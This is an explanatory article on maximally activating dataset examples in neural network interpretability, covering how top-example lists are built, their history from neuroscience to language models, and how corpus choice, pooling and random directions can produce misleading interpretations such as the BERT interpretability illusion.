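# Maximally activating dataset examples and the illusions they create

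## What a maximally activating example is

A maximally activating dataset example, or top example, is an input from a collection of texts or images for which a chosen part of a neural network takes one of its highest values in that collection. Researchers gather a handful of these inputs and look for what they have in common to find out what that part of the network responds to. If the ten strongest sentences for a neuron all concern baseball, the obvious guess is that the neuron responds to baseball. The method requires a collection to search and access to the network's internal values, but no annotated data.

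### Units and their activations

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer is a row of numbers that the network calculates from the numbers in the layer before, and a neuron is one place in such a row. The neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a simple function. In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), the incoming values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so the sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the neuron's activation on this input is 0.666.

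A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate activation for each neuron at every token. In convolutional image networks, the counterpart of a neuron is a channel. A filter slides across the image and produces the channel's map of values, one for each position. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the whole channel a neuron, while others use the word for a single position in the map.

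A layer's activations at one token form a vector x. A direction is any vector v in the same space, and its activation on an input is the dot product ⟨x, v⟩. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) treats a neuron as the special case in which v has a one in a single place and zeros everywhere else. If x = (0.2, 0.4, 0.6), the direction (0, 0, 1) gives 0.6, the activation of the third neuron, and the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0) gives 0.3, the average of the first two.

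Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one kind of thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that a web browser sends) and Korean text. In the image network Inception v1, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network has more features of the data to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each feature with its own combination of neurons. These combinations overlap, which works as long as few of the features occur at once.

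Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict that token with certainty but must split its probability among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training to minimise this loss will therefore favour the neuron that fires on two unrelated contexts.

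A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second network, and its task in training is to rewrite the activation vectors of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here b is a fixed offset, the d_i are the learned directions, and f_i(x) is the amount of direction i in the sum. An encoder computes the amounts as f_i(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)_i, where W is a learned matrix and c is a second offset. A penalty during training keeps most of the amounts at zero. Each learned direction is an SAE feature, and f_i(x) is its activation. Because the encoder computes the activation, it is not exactly the dot product with d_i. Bricken and colleagues obtained 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons in the run they examined most closely.

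Here, a *unit* means a neuron, a channel, an SAE feature or a direction that a researcher picks by some other means. Each yields a single number per token or position.

### From a corpus to a list

The procedure is short. Choose a unit and a corpus S, the collection to search. Run the network over every input x in S and record the unit's activation a_t(x) at each token t, or at each position of an image. Reduce these to one score per input, most often the highest value:

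a(x) = max over t of a_t(x)

Researchers then sort the inputs by score and keep the top k. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, followed this rule for all 458,752 neurons in one type of layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reason to score an input by its maximum activation is that a unit may well respond strongly at one token and not at all at the others. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, call this expectation reasonable and trace it through earlier work.

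Suppose now a corpus of six texts, each of four words, with every word a single token. The numbers are invented.

| No. | Text | Activation at each word | Highest | Mean | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He tuned her violin | 0, 0, 1, 9 | 9 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 2 | Violin lessons start Monday | 8, 1, 0, 0 | 8 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 3 | Cold waves hit rocks | 3, 6, 3, 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | The tide came in | 2, 5, 3, 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
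| 5 | My dog barked twice | 0, 7, 1, 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | Prices rose in May | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

With the highest value as the score and k = 2, the list consists of texts 1 and 2, and a reader would conclude that the unit responds to violins. Scoring by the mean instead puts texts 3 and 4 first, so the unit seems to be about the sea. Scoring by the last word's value alone puts texts 1 and 3 first, which have nothing obvious in common. With the highest value as the score again, k = 3 adds the text with the dog, and k = 4 adds the one with the waves. In a smaller corpus of only texts 3, 4 and 6, scoring by the highest value also puts the sea texts first. The list changes even though the network doesn't, because it depends on the unit, the corpus, the scoring rule and k together.

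Researchers call the scoring step pooling, and the choice of pooling rule matters on real networks too. According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), summing an image channel's activations over the whole picture favours images that show the concept in many places, whereas taking the maximum favours images with one strong, localised instance. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) uses the standard deviation alongside the mean, because the mean alone cannot distinguish a strong response in a few places from a weak one in many. The best rule can also vary by task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which uses pooled activations to gauge how far a text deals with environmental, social or governance matters, reports that the last token worked best for the environmental task and the maximum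 for the other two.

A search can only find examples that are in the corpus. In *DUNE*, a method for splitting polysemantic units into purer ones, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) state that the choice of dataset defines which concepts their procedure can extract. Their example is an image unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. Searching a corpus without violins would not reveal the unit's response to them. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a neuron in the language model BERT whose top sentences were about the meaning of songs in one corpus and about dated historical events in another. The examples drawn from a single corpus can also vary, so *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tests the choice of corpus and the random draw separately, with four corpora in one experiment and five draws in another.

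The value of k determines how much of the unit's behaviour the reader sees. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) defines a neuron's activation distribution as the set of its activations over the whole dataset, and a top-k list shows only the extreme upper end of that distribution. A larger k includes lower activations and, as Bağcı and colleagues observe, may capture a wider variety of concepts. They rank pairs of image and position rather than whole images, so one image can appear several times in the list. (Ranked word by word in the same way, text 3 above would appear twice among the top six.) Many published lists are not strictly the top k. For example, a method that *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses for comparison stores the 1,000 highest activations of each feature and draws 15 inputs from them at random.

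Some units also take negative values, so a single list covers only one end of their range. Choi and colleagues studied neurons like this and made two lists for each, one with the most positive examples and one with the most negative. One neuron is most negative on excerpts about Portland and Puget Sound, and most positive on excerpts that mention the eastern Sierra or breweries on the east coast. Either list alone would have suggested a narrower reading. They caution that the behaviour they want to explain sometimes depends on activations in the middle of the range, which neither list contains.

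### Four claims that a list may suggest

A reader who sees a clear pattern in a list, such as the two violin texts, may draw any of four conclusions, each of which requires more evidence than the one before.

1. The concept is common among the top examples for this unit in this corpus.
2. Inputs with the concept activate the unit.
3. Only inputs with the concept activate the unit.
4. The network uses the unit for the concept.

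The list itself can support claim 1 if the pattern is really there and would not be just as easy to find in a few random texts from the same corpus.

To test claim 2, one has to collect inputs that contain the concept and measure how often the unit activates on them. The top examples can't show this, because they are selected for high activation and so exclude inputs that contain the concept but don't activate the unit. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". No top example contradicts the label. Adding five random texts hardly helps. If a share p of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − (1 − p)^5, or roughly 5p, and in a large corpus p is tiny.

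In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) did something close to this without relying on a label. They showed a language model 15 activating excerpts for each SAE feature, had it write ten new texts of the same sort, and counted how many of these activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored 0.9 or higher on an automated test of interpretability, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, including 23 that responded to at most a fifth. Poor writing by the language model does not explain the failures. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples. The 82 features are only six per cent of those tested, but the filters had already removed nearly four fifths of the features sampled, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that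 this may tilt the analysis towards simpler features.

Claim 3 is the converse of claim 2 and concerns everything that activates the unit. It is false in the table, where the dog scores 7 and the waves 6, but a reader who sees only the top k = 2 examples sees neither. Claim 3 is harder to establish than claim 2 because violin texts are no longer enough. One must also account for inputs that nobody thought of, in corpora that nobody searched, at weak activations as well as strong ones. Bricken and colleagues, who call this property specificity and the one in claim 2 sensitivity, measured specificity for an SAE feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5, so top examples come from the range in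 which the feature is most specific. The feature is not fully sensitive either, since it is inactive on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different feature fires.

Both claims hold less well for ordinary neurons. Huang and colleagues took 300 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL whose machine-written labels scored in the top 0.6%. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the test strings that fitted its label (claim 2), and 50% of the strings that activated it fitted the label (claim 3). The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall because it treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. Someone who treats the neuron as a detector of the concept would swap the two terms. One neuron labeled "days of the week" activates on a sentence containing "Wednesday" but not on one containing "Thursday", and it also activates on a sentence about Philadelphia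 and the Declaration of Independence.

Claim 4 is about how the activation affects later parts of the network, which a list of inputs doesn't directly show. Testing it requires changing the unit's value and observing the output. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero and saw the model's predictions of Arabic text get worse. Huang and colleagues ran the model on prompts such as "The year after Y is", replaced a neuron's value with the one it had taken for a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match that year. They found no evidence that the neurons play the causal role their labels suggest. The model may still have the concepts, since many neurons may represent them together, which Huang and colleagues consider likely.

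A unit's inputs and its effects may even concern different things. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business but, when amplified, makes words related to war more likely. Together, its inputs and effects suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which the top examples alone would not have suggested. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) compares inputs and effects systematically in the Gemma 2 language models. It gives each SAE feature an input score, which measures how well the tokens that activate the feature match the tokens it promotes, and an output score, which measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of those promoted tokens. Features seldom score high on both. One feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an output score of almost zero, and forcing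 it to a high value makes the model repeat "school". Another, in layer 22, has an input score of zero but, at a suitable strength, makes the model write fluently about hair. Claim 4 can therefore hold for a concept that does not appear in the activating tokens.

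## How top examples became the usual evidence for a unit's meaning

### Preferred stimuli in neuroscience

Neuroscientists looked for the inputs that make a single cell respond most strongly long before anyone did so for an artificial network. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the idea to a 1950s experiment in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat images and recorded cells firing in its primary visual cortex. One cell fired strongly at a bar of light if the bar had a certain position and orientation. Neuroscientists call such inputs the cell's preferred stimuli. Later researchers used the same technique to find cells further along the visual pathway that respond to more complex patterns. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, cite a 1984 study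 of macaques by Robert Desimone, Charles Gross and others as evidence that some cells in the temporal cortex may be highly selective for faces or hands.

The best-known case comes from Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and others' 2005 study of human patients. As Feucht and Bau recount, one cell in the hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name, but not to other famous actors. Another cell responded to Jennifer Aniston, and such cells became popularly known as "Jennifer Aniston cells". Gabriel Kreiman, who co-authored the study, has since come to doubt this line of work.

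One reason for caution is that a researcher can show a patient only a limited number of pictures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cell responds to 50 of the 10,000 people and things a patient would recognise, and the researcher shows pictures of 100 of the 10,000, chosen at random. The chance that the cell responds to none of the pictures is 0.995^100, or about 61%, and the chance that it responds to exactly one is about 30%. So among such cells that respond to at least one picture, about three quarters respond to only one. Each of these would look like a cell for one person or thing, although it also responds to 49 others the researcher never showed.

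*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes work on individual units in image models as "the single-unit electrophysiology of artificial neural networks". It cites neurons found in both kinds of system, such as detectors of oriented edges and of colour contrast. Artificial units are much easier to study because a researcher can record all of them on millions of inputs, far more than in biological experiments, although someone still chooses those inputs.

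### Image networks

With the neuroscience in mind, Le and colleagues asked whether a cell for faces could arise in a network trained without labels. Their network had nine layers and a billion connections, and it learned to reconstruct still frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They assembled 37,000 test images, 13,026 of them faces. They then tried 20 activation thresholds for each neuron and looked for the neuron that best separated the faces from the rest. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the images correctly. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best neuron in the same network before training scored 67.0%. When they removed the images with detectable faces from the training data and trained again, the best neuron scored 72.5%.

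Le and colleagues then used the top examples as a check. They printed the 48 test images that activated the neuron most, beside an image they had optimised to maximise its output. Both the test images and the optimised image showed faces. They used two methods because the top images may reflect noise, while the optimisation may get stuck at a local optimum. The 48 images alone would have been weak evidence, because faces made up 35% of the test set and a random draw of 48 would have contained about 17. The case for the face neuron rests mainly on the accuracy figures, which required thousands of labeled images and a concept that the researchers had picked in advance.

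The same procedure produced the "cat neuron" that made the work famous. It scored 74.8% on a set of 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other images. A third neuron, for human bodies, scored 76.7%. Its top examples are all black and white because, as Le and colleagues explain, the whole test set for bodies was black and white. A reader who saw only the top examples might instead suppose that the neuron responds to a lack of colour.

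Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did not start with a target concept. They trained a network on ImageNet (1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes) and showed the nine strongest activations on the validation images for a random subset of channels in each layer. They preferred this to a single optimised image because nine real examples give some idea of how much an input can vary and still activate the channel. Next to each image patch they printed a reconstruction of what had caused the activation. They made it by setting all other activations in the layer to zero and passing the remaining one backwards through the network, approximately reversing each operation until they reached pixels.

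The reconstructions mattered because the patches could mislead. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine patches seem to have little in common because their foreground objects all differ, but the reconstructions highlight the grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square over test images and found that a channel's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the reconstruction, though they printed only three images of this kind. The pictures also revealed faults in the first two layers of the leading network of the time. Using smaller filters that moved in finer steps corrected these faults and improved the network's accuracy.

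Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, left out the reconstructions. They treated each unit as if it were an object detector. They computed its activation on about 10 million image regions, sorted the regions, dropped those that overlapped too much with a higher-ranked one, and displayed the top 16. Girshick and colleagues chose both the regions and the units, so their claim that the method lets the unit "speak for itself" is generous. They displayed six of 256 units as a representative sample, with more in an appendix. They reported that one of the six fires on both dog faces and arrays of dots, which makes it an early published example of a polysemantic unit. Averaging the regions into one picture would have hidden this mixture, and they had deliberately avoided doing so.

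In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) turned the interpretation of top images into a measurement. They compared a network that classified objects with one that classified scenes, such as bedrooms and art galleries. To find which part of a top image mattered to a unit, they made about 5,000 copies of the image, each with a small patch of random pixels in a different place, and recorded how much the activation changed. In the last convolutional stage, the region that influenced a unit was about 72 pixels wide, although the architecture allowed 195. They cropped each unit's top 60 images to the regions that activated it and showed them to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers wrote a label in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and sorted the label into one of six groups, ranging from simple colours to whole scenes.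 Three images with strongly negative scores were included to check that the workers were paying attention.

For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than 75% of the top images fitted the unit's label. Zhou and colleagues call the share of images that fit the label precision, but somebody wrote each label after looking at those same images. A high precision doesn't show how the unit responds to the concept in other images.

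Zhou and colleagues then took 8,220 images in which people had already outlined and named the objects, and measured how well the area where a unit was active matched the outlines. A unit scores lower if it misses objects or is active where the object is absent. Many units did well, which is much better evidence for calling them "object detectors" than the 60 images. However, 115 of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage of the scene network did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these may represent textures or parts of objects, or that the network had not finished learning. Some of the labels were also too broad. Six units detect lamps, for instance, but each responds to a particular type of lamp, so the label "lamp" fits everything in each unit's list but covers more than the unit responds to.

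By 2019, looking at a unit's nine highest-activating images was common practice, according to Nguyen and colleagues, who also listed its drawbacks. The dataset may not contain the images that would reveal most about the unit. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, the picture alone isn't enough to tell whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. And if several types of image activate the unit, the top nine may all be of one type. Christian Szegedy and others had raised a more basic worry in 2013, when they reported that the top images for random directions look just as coherent as those for single units.

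None of this slowed the practice much. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) observes that nearly every method for interpreting image features relies on the images that activate them most. Such images have also become part of how researchers define "interpretable". In a common type of experiment, people see a unit's most and least activating images, then decide which set a new image belongs to. If they choose correctly, the unit counts as interpretable. A unit could pass this test and still respond to unrelated things at moderate activations, because the test uses only the two extremes.

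### From images to text

Early work on single units in language networks usually began with a concept. Researchers looked for units that tracked quotation marks, the length of a text or the sentiment of a review, and found some. In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) began with the unit instead. They studied convolutional networks for translation and text classification. For each unit, they averaged the activation over all positions in a sentence and retrieved the training sentences with the highest averages.

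They did not leave the interpretation of these sentences to the eye. A parser split each sentence into its phrases and words, and a second program split the words into smaller meaningful parts. Every piece became a candidate concept. To test a candidate such as "the ball", they repeated it ("the ball the ball the ball…") until it was as long as an average training sentence, ran the network on the result, and recorded the unit's mean activation. The three candidates with the highest values became the unit's concepts. Na and colleagues then calculated a selectivity score:

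selectivity = (μ₊ − μ₋) / (highest activation − lowest activation)

Here μ₊ is the mean activation on sentences with the concepts and μ₋ the mean on training sentences without them. The denominator is the range of the unit's activation over the whole training set. On every dataset, sentences with the concepts activated the units significantly more than random sentences did.

This goes further than a list because it measures the response to a concept on sentences outside the top few. But it takes its candidate concepts from the list, so it can't find a concept that occurs in none of the top sentences. The concepts also don't account for everything in the list. One unit received the concepts "legal", "law" and "legislative", and four of the five top sentences that the paper prints for it contain one of these words, but the fifth is "Animal feed must be safe for animal health."

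The work that did most to bring the method to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, was *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). About two thirds of a transformer's parameters lie in its feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately. Leaving out a constant, Geva and colleagues write the output of such a layer as

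FF(x) = Σ ReLU(x · k_i) v_i

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" calls the vector k_i, which holds the incoming weights of neuron i, a key. For an input x, the neuron's activation is ReLU(x · k_i). The neuron adds a second vector v_i, called the value, to the output in proportion to its activation. The paper conjectures that each key detects a pattern in the text so far and that its value favours the words likely to come next.

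They sampled ten of the 4,096 keys in each of their model's 16 layers. For each of these 160 keys, they computed the activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training data, a large set of Wikipedia articles. (The prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and the whole sentence.) Graduate students then read the 25 prefixes with the highest activations, one student per key, and described any pattern that occurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered between 65% and 80% of the prefixes they read. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. For example, one key in the first layer responds to text that ends in "substitutes". Patterns based on meaning were more common in the upper layers, where one key responds to passages about television shows.

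The success rate of 160 out of 160 depends heavily on the threshold of three. Geva and colleagues justify the threshold by arguing that a pattern would be unlikely to recur that often in random sentences. This is surely right for three prefixes that all end in "substitutes", but less clear for broad topics. If 5% of the corpus is about a given topic, the chance that at least three of 25 random prefixes are about it is about 13%. If a reader would accept any of 20 such topics, and the topics are independent, the chance of finding at least one recurring that often is 93%. The students did not read random sets of prefixes for comparison, so the study doesn't show how many of the semantic patterns would have appeared anyway. The average of 3.6 patterns per key also fits poorly with the idea that a key has one meaning.

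Geva and colleagues also ran two tests that did not depend on what the students saw. For 1,600 keys, they removed the first, the last or a random token from each of the top 50 prefixes and measured the change in activation. Removing the last token had a larger effect than removing the first, though the effect was weaker in the upper layers. This supports the claim that shallow patterns dominate in the lower layers. They also converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and compared the top-ranked word with the word that actually followed the key's top prefix. The two almost never matched in the lower layers, but from layer 11 on, agreement rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. In one of the clearest cases, the value's top-ranked word is "part", and 92% of its key's top 50 prefixes continue with that word. For most neurons, though, the top-ranked word and the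 next word still differ, and the comparison doesn't test how changing a neuron's activation affects the model's predictions.

The field was still young. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2022) reviewed work on feed-forward neurons from 2018 to 2022 and selected seven papers, including Geva and colleagues' study and the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which appeared months later and found that a neuron's pattern could change with the corpus.

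Online tools soon made the lists public. Neuroscope, a website that Neel Nanda launched in 2022, displays the top texts for every neuron in a range of language models. When sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular in 2023, researchers applied the same method to their features. The method needed little change because an SAE's output, like a feed-forward layer's in Geva and colleagues' account, is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an activation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes up this parallel and finds little difference in how well people can interpret the two. If anything, SAEs made the lists more necessary, because training one produces thousands of unnamed directions, and somebody has to find out what each one responds to.

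### Why the method won

Top examples appealed to researchers mainly because using them doesn't require deciding in advance what to look for. Another approach is to collect inputs with known concepts and check which units respond to them. David Bau and others did this for image networks in 2017, using a dataset in which people had marked a wide variety of concepts pixel by pixel. Na and colleagues point out that extending such a method to a concept outside the dataset takes more labeled images or more human annotation. By contrast, searching a corpus for top examples can turn up a concept that no one had thought to include, like the grass in Zeiler and Fergus's example.

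Finding top examples also takes little computation. Running a network on a text computes the activations of all its neurons anyway, so one pass over the corpus is enough for every unit. The program keeps the k highest values for each unit, together with their places in the corpus, and replaces the lowest whenever it finds a higher one. For a million units and k = 16, that is 16 million entries, which fit on an ordinary computer. Activation maximisation, by contrast, needs a separate optimisation for each unit. Without added constraints, it often produces noise that activates the unit strongly but is unrecognisable to people, as Nguyen and colleagues show for an image network's "bell pepper" unit. Top examples are real images and sentences, and the workers who labelled them for Zhou and colleagues needed no training in machine learning.

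Reading the lists took the most work. Geva and colleagues' students got through 160 keys, about a quarter of one per cent of those in a model that was small even then. In 2023 OpenAI automated this step too, using a language model to write labels for neurons from their top excerpts. This largely removed the last limit on scale, but it also meant that no person was reading the excerpts who might have noticed details like the sentence about animal feed.

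Looking for the texts that activate a neuron is probably still the most common way to study it. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) divide research on neurons in language models into studies of what activates them, what effect they have, and how the two are related. They call the first kind, which typically relies on top examples, "possibly the most frequent", though this is their impression of the literature rather than a count. Their own tool also shows top examples, 16 per list, from a corpus of about 20 million tokens.

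They built it because newer models have made a single list less informative. In many current models, including the Llama family, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

activation = Swish(g) · u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

Both g and u depend on the input, and either can be negative. Swish(g) has the same sign as g, so the activation is positive whenever g and u have the same sign. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of the model OLMo-7B whose outgoing weights favour the word "again". When g and u are both positive, they found no obvious pattern in the top texts. The strongest activation is on "door" and the next is on the end of "volcanoes". When both are negative, which happens on 17% of tokens, the strongest activations tend to occur where "again" would fit as the next word, for example after "once". Swish never falls below about −0.28, so these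 activations stay comparatively small, and a list of the neuron's highest activations overall would contain only texts where g and u are both positive.

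## The BERT experiment that read the same neurons on four corpora

A unit may also need more than one list of examples because each list depends on its corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues found this problem in 2021 while looking for neurons with clear meanings in BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors. In pilot experiments with a single corpus, they found consistent patterns for many neurons, but many of those patterns disappeared when they checked them on a different corpus.

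### Neuron 221

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" uses neuron 221 in BERT's last layer as its main example. The researchers ran the model on 164,246 questions from the website Quora and looked at those that activated the neuron most. The paper prints three of them, which ask for the meaning of Eric Clapton's "Angel", Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill" and Tears for Fears' "Mad World". A reader would conclude that the neuron responds to song titles, or perhaps to this way of wording a question.

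The top examples from 58,645 Wikipedia sentences were about dated events, not the meaning of songs. On 16 June 2006, Everton football club was in talks about a new stadium; on 15 September 1940, an RAF pilot rammed a German bomber; on 20 August 2010, the manager of the band Queen announced a record contract. These examples suggest that the neuron responds to historical events, or to sentences that open with a date. The top examples from 198,085 sentences in online novels suggest a different pattern. One character pulls a document from a briefcase, another takes a business card from a pocket, and another takes a walkie-talkie out of his coat.

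BERT's weights were the same in every run, and only the sentences changed. The dataset determined which part of a neuron's behaviour a reader saw. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this effect an interpretability illusion, because each list shows a consistent pattern that looks like the neuron's meaning but doesn't carry over to the next corpus. Vijayakumar concludes from results like this that a fixed set of neurons encodes different information depending on the dataset, but that can't be literally true if the weights stay fixed.

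### Reading 87 sets of ten sentences

Bolukbasi and colleagues needed one vector for each sentence to find out whether neuron 221 was unusual. According to *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, BERT adds a special symbol called CLS in front of every input. Like any token, CLS has a vector of activations in each layer. Bolukbasi and colleagues used its last-layer vector of 768 numbers to represent the whole sentence, as the sentence's embedding. This gave each neuron exactly one activation per sentence, so they didn't need to pool activations over tokens. They computed embeddings for 624,712 sentences from four corpora, using the standard BERT-base model without further training.

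Bolukbasi and colleagues then picked random neurons and random directions in the 768-dimensional space, and retrieved the ten sentences in a corpus with the highest activations for each. As a control, they also drew sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators read each set and looked for patterns, which they defined as a property, such as a topic, a phrase or a certain length, shared by at least three of the ten sentences. The annotators, apparently the researchers themselves, knew which corpus a set came from but not whether it contained top examples or random sentences.

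The table gives the number of sets in which both annotators found a pattern.

| Corpus | Kind of text | Sentences | Neurons | Random directions | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | Questions from Quora | 164,246 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| QNLI | Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 9 |
| Wiki | Random sample of Wikipedia | 203,736 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 9 |
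| Books | Online novels | 198,085 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| All | | 624,712 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 27 of 33 (82%) | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The samples are small, but the gap between top examples and random sets is much too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the share with a pattern is about 61% to 91% for neurons and about 5% to 31% for random sets. Patterns in the top examples also covered more of the ten sentences, averaging 6.8 for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.05 for the few random sets that had a pattern.

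The experiment also compared neurons with random directions, which training had not singled out. The top examples for a random direction showed patterns as often as those for a neuron, as in Szegedy and others' work on image networks. Later researchers have repeated the comparison on newer models. If almost any direction produces a coherent list of top examples, a coherent list is very weak evidence that the network uses a particular neuron for the concept those examples share.

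Both annotators found a pattern in only 5 of the 12 lists of top examples from the novels, compared with 42 of the 46 lists from the other corpora. The patterns they reported closely follow what each corpus is about. They noted relationship advice and programming on Quora, population statistics and school districts in the Wikipedia corpora, and flirtation and medieval Europe in the novels. Because the annotators knew the corpus, they may have been more likely to see the topics they expected from it.

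To measure how much the patterns varied, Bolukbasi and colleagues merged each neuron's descriptions when they meant the same thing, then counted the distinct patterns. The average was 2.5 per neuron across the four corpora. The claim that the lists conflict rests mainly on this average, which is harder to interpret than the percentages. Each neuron needs four lists to cover all four corpora, so the 25 neuron lists in the table could fully cover only six neurons. If they belong to 25 different neurons, as the paper's wording suggests, the table shows each neuron on only one corpus. The paper also reports 204 annotator readings in total, 30 more than two readings of each of the 87 sets, so the average may include lists that the table leaves out.

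Some of the 2.5 patterns may also come from the same list, since a list can have more than one. One annotator found 40 patterns in 25 lists. The study lacked a baseline, which could have been made by splitting one corpus in half, making a list for the same neuron from each half, and counting how often the two lists showed different patterns. Without it, we can't tell how much of the variation comes from changing the corpus and how much from reading any second list. The study therefore shows clearly that the illusion exists, but not what share of neurons it affects. Later work, including *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, has varied the corpus for SAE features.

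### How one direction can give two unrelated lists

An invented example with two dimensions instead of 768 shows how the same direction can produce unrelated lists. Corpus A consists of questions and corpus B of sentences from novels. Each sentence is a point, and the last two columns give its dot products with two directions.

| Corpus | Subject | Embedding | Activation along (1, 0) | Activation along (−0.6, 0.8) |
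|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A song | (5.0, 8.0) | 5.0 | 3.40 |
| A | A song | (4.8, 8.2) | 4.8 | 3.68 |
| A | A recipe | (3.0, 8.1) | 3.0 | 4.68 |
| A | A recipe | (2.8, 7.9) | 2.8 | 4.64 |
| B | Emptying a pocket | (4.9, 1.0) | 4.9 | −2.14 |
| B | Emptying a pocket | (4.7, 1.2) | 4.7 | −1.86 |
| B | The weather | (3.1, 0.9) | 3.1 | −1.14 |
| B | The weather | (2.9, 1.1) | 2.9 | −0.86 |

The direction (1, 0) is the first neuron. Its top two sentences in corpus A are about songs, and its top two in corpus B are about emptying pockets. The activations are almost the same (5.0 and 4.8 in A, 4.9 and 4.7 in B), but the two groups lie about 7 apart because they differ in the second coordinate, which has no effect on activation in this direction.

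The arbitrary direction (−0.6, 0.8) gives two lists that are just as tidy, one about recipes and one about the weather. Patterns appear because sentences on the same subject lie close together. For any direction v of length 1 and any two embeddings a and b,

|⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨b, v⟩| ≤ ‖a − b‖

so two neighbouring sentences have similar activations along every direction. If one of them is among the highest, the other is likely to be as well. Not every direction gives a clean list, however. Along (0, 1), the top two sentences in A are a song (8.2) and a recipe (8.1).

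Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a concept might be arranged in such a space. A *global concept* becomes more common along a certain direction from any starting point. If mathematics were a global concept, moving far enough in its direction would lead to more mathematical sentences from Quora, Wikipedia and novels alike. A *dataset-level concept* also has a direction, but the direction has this meaning only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie. A *local concept* is only a cluster. If mathematics were a local concept, sentences about it would lie near one another but would not become steadily more common in any direction.

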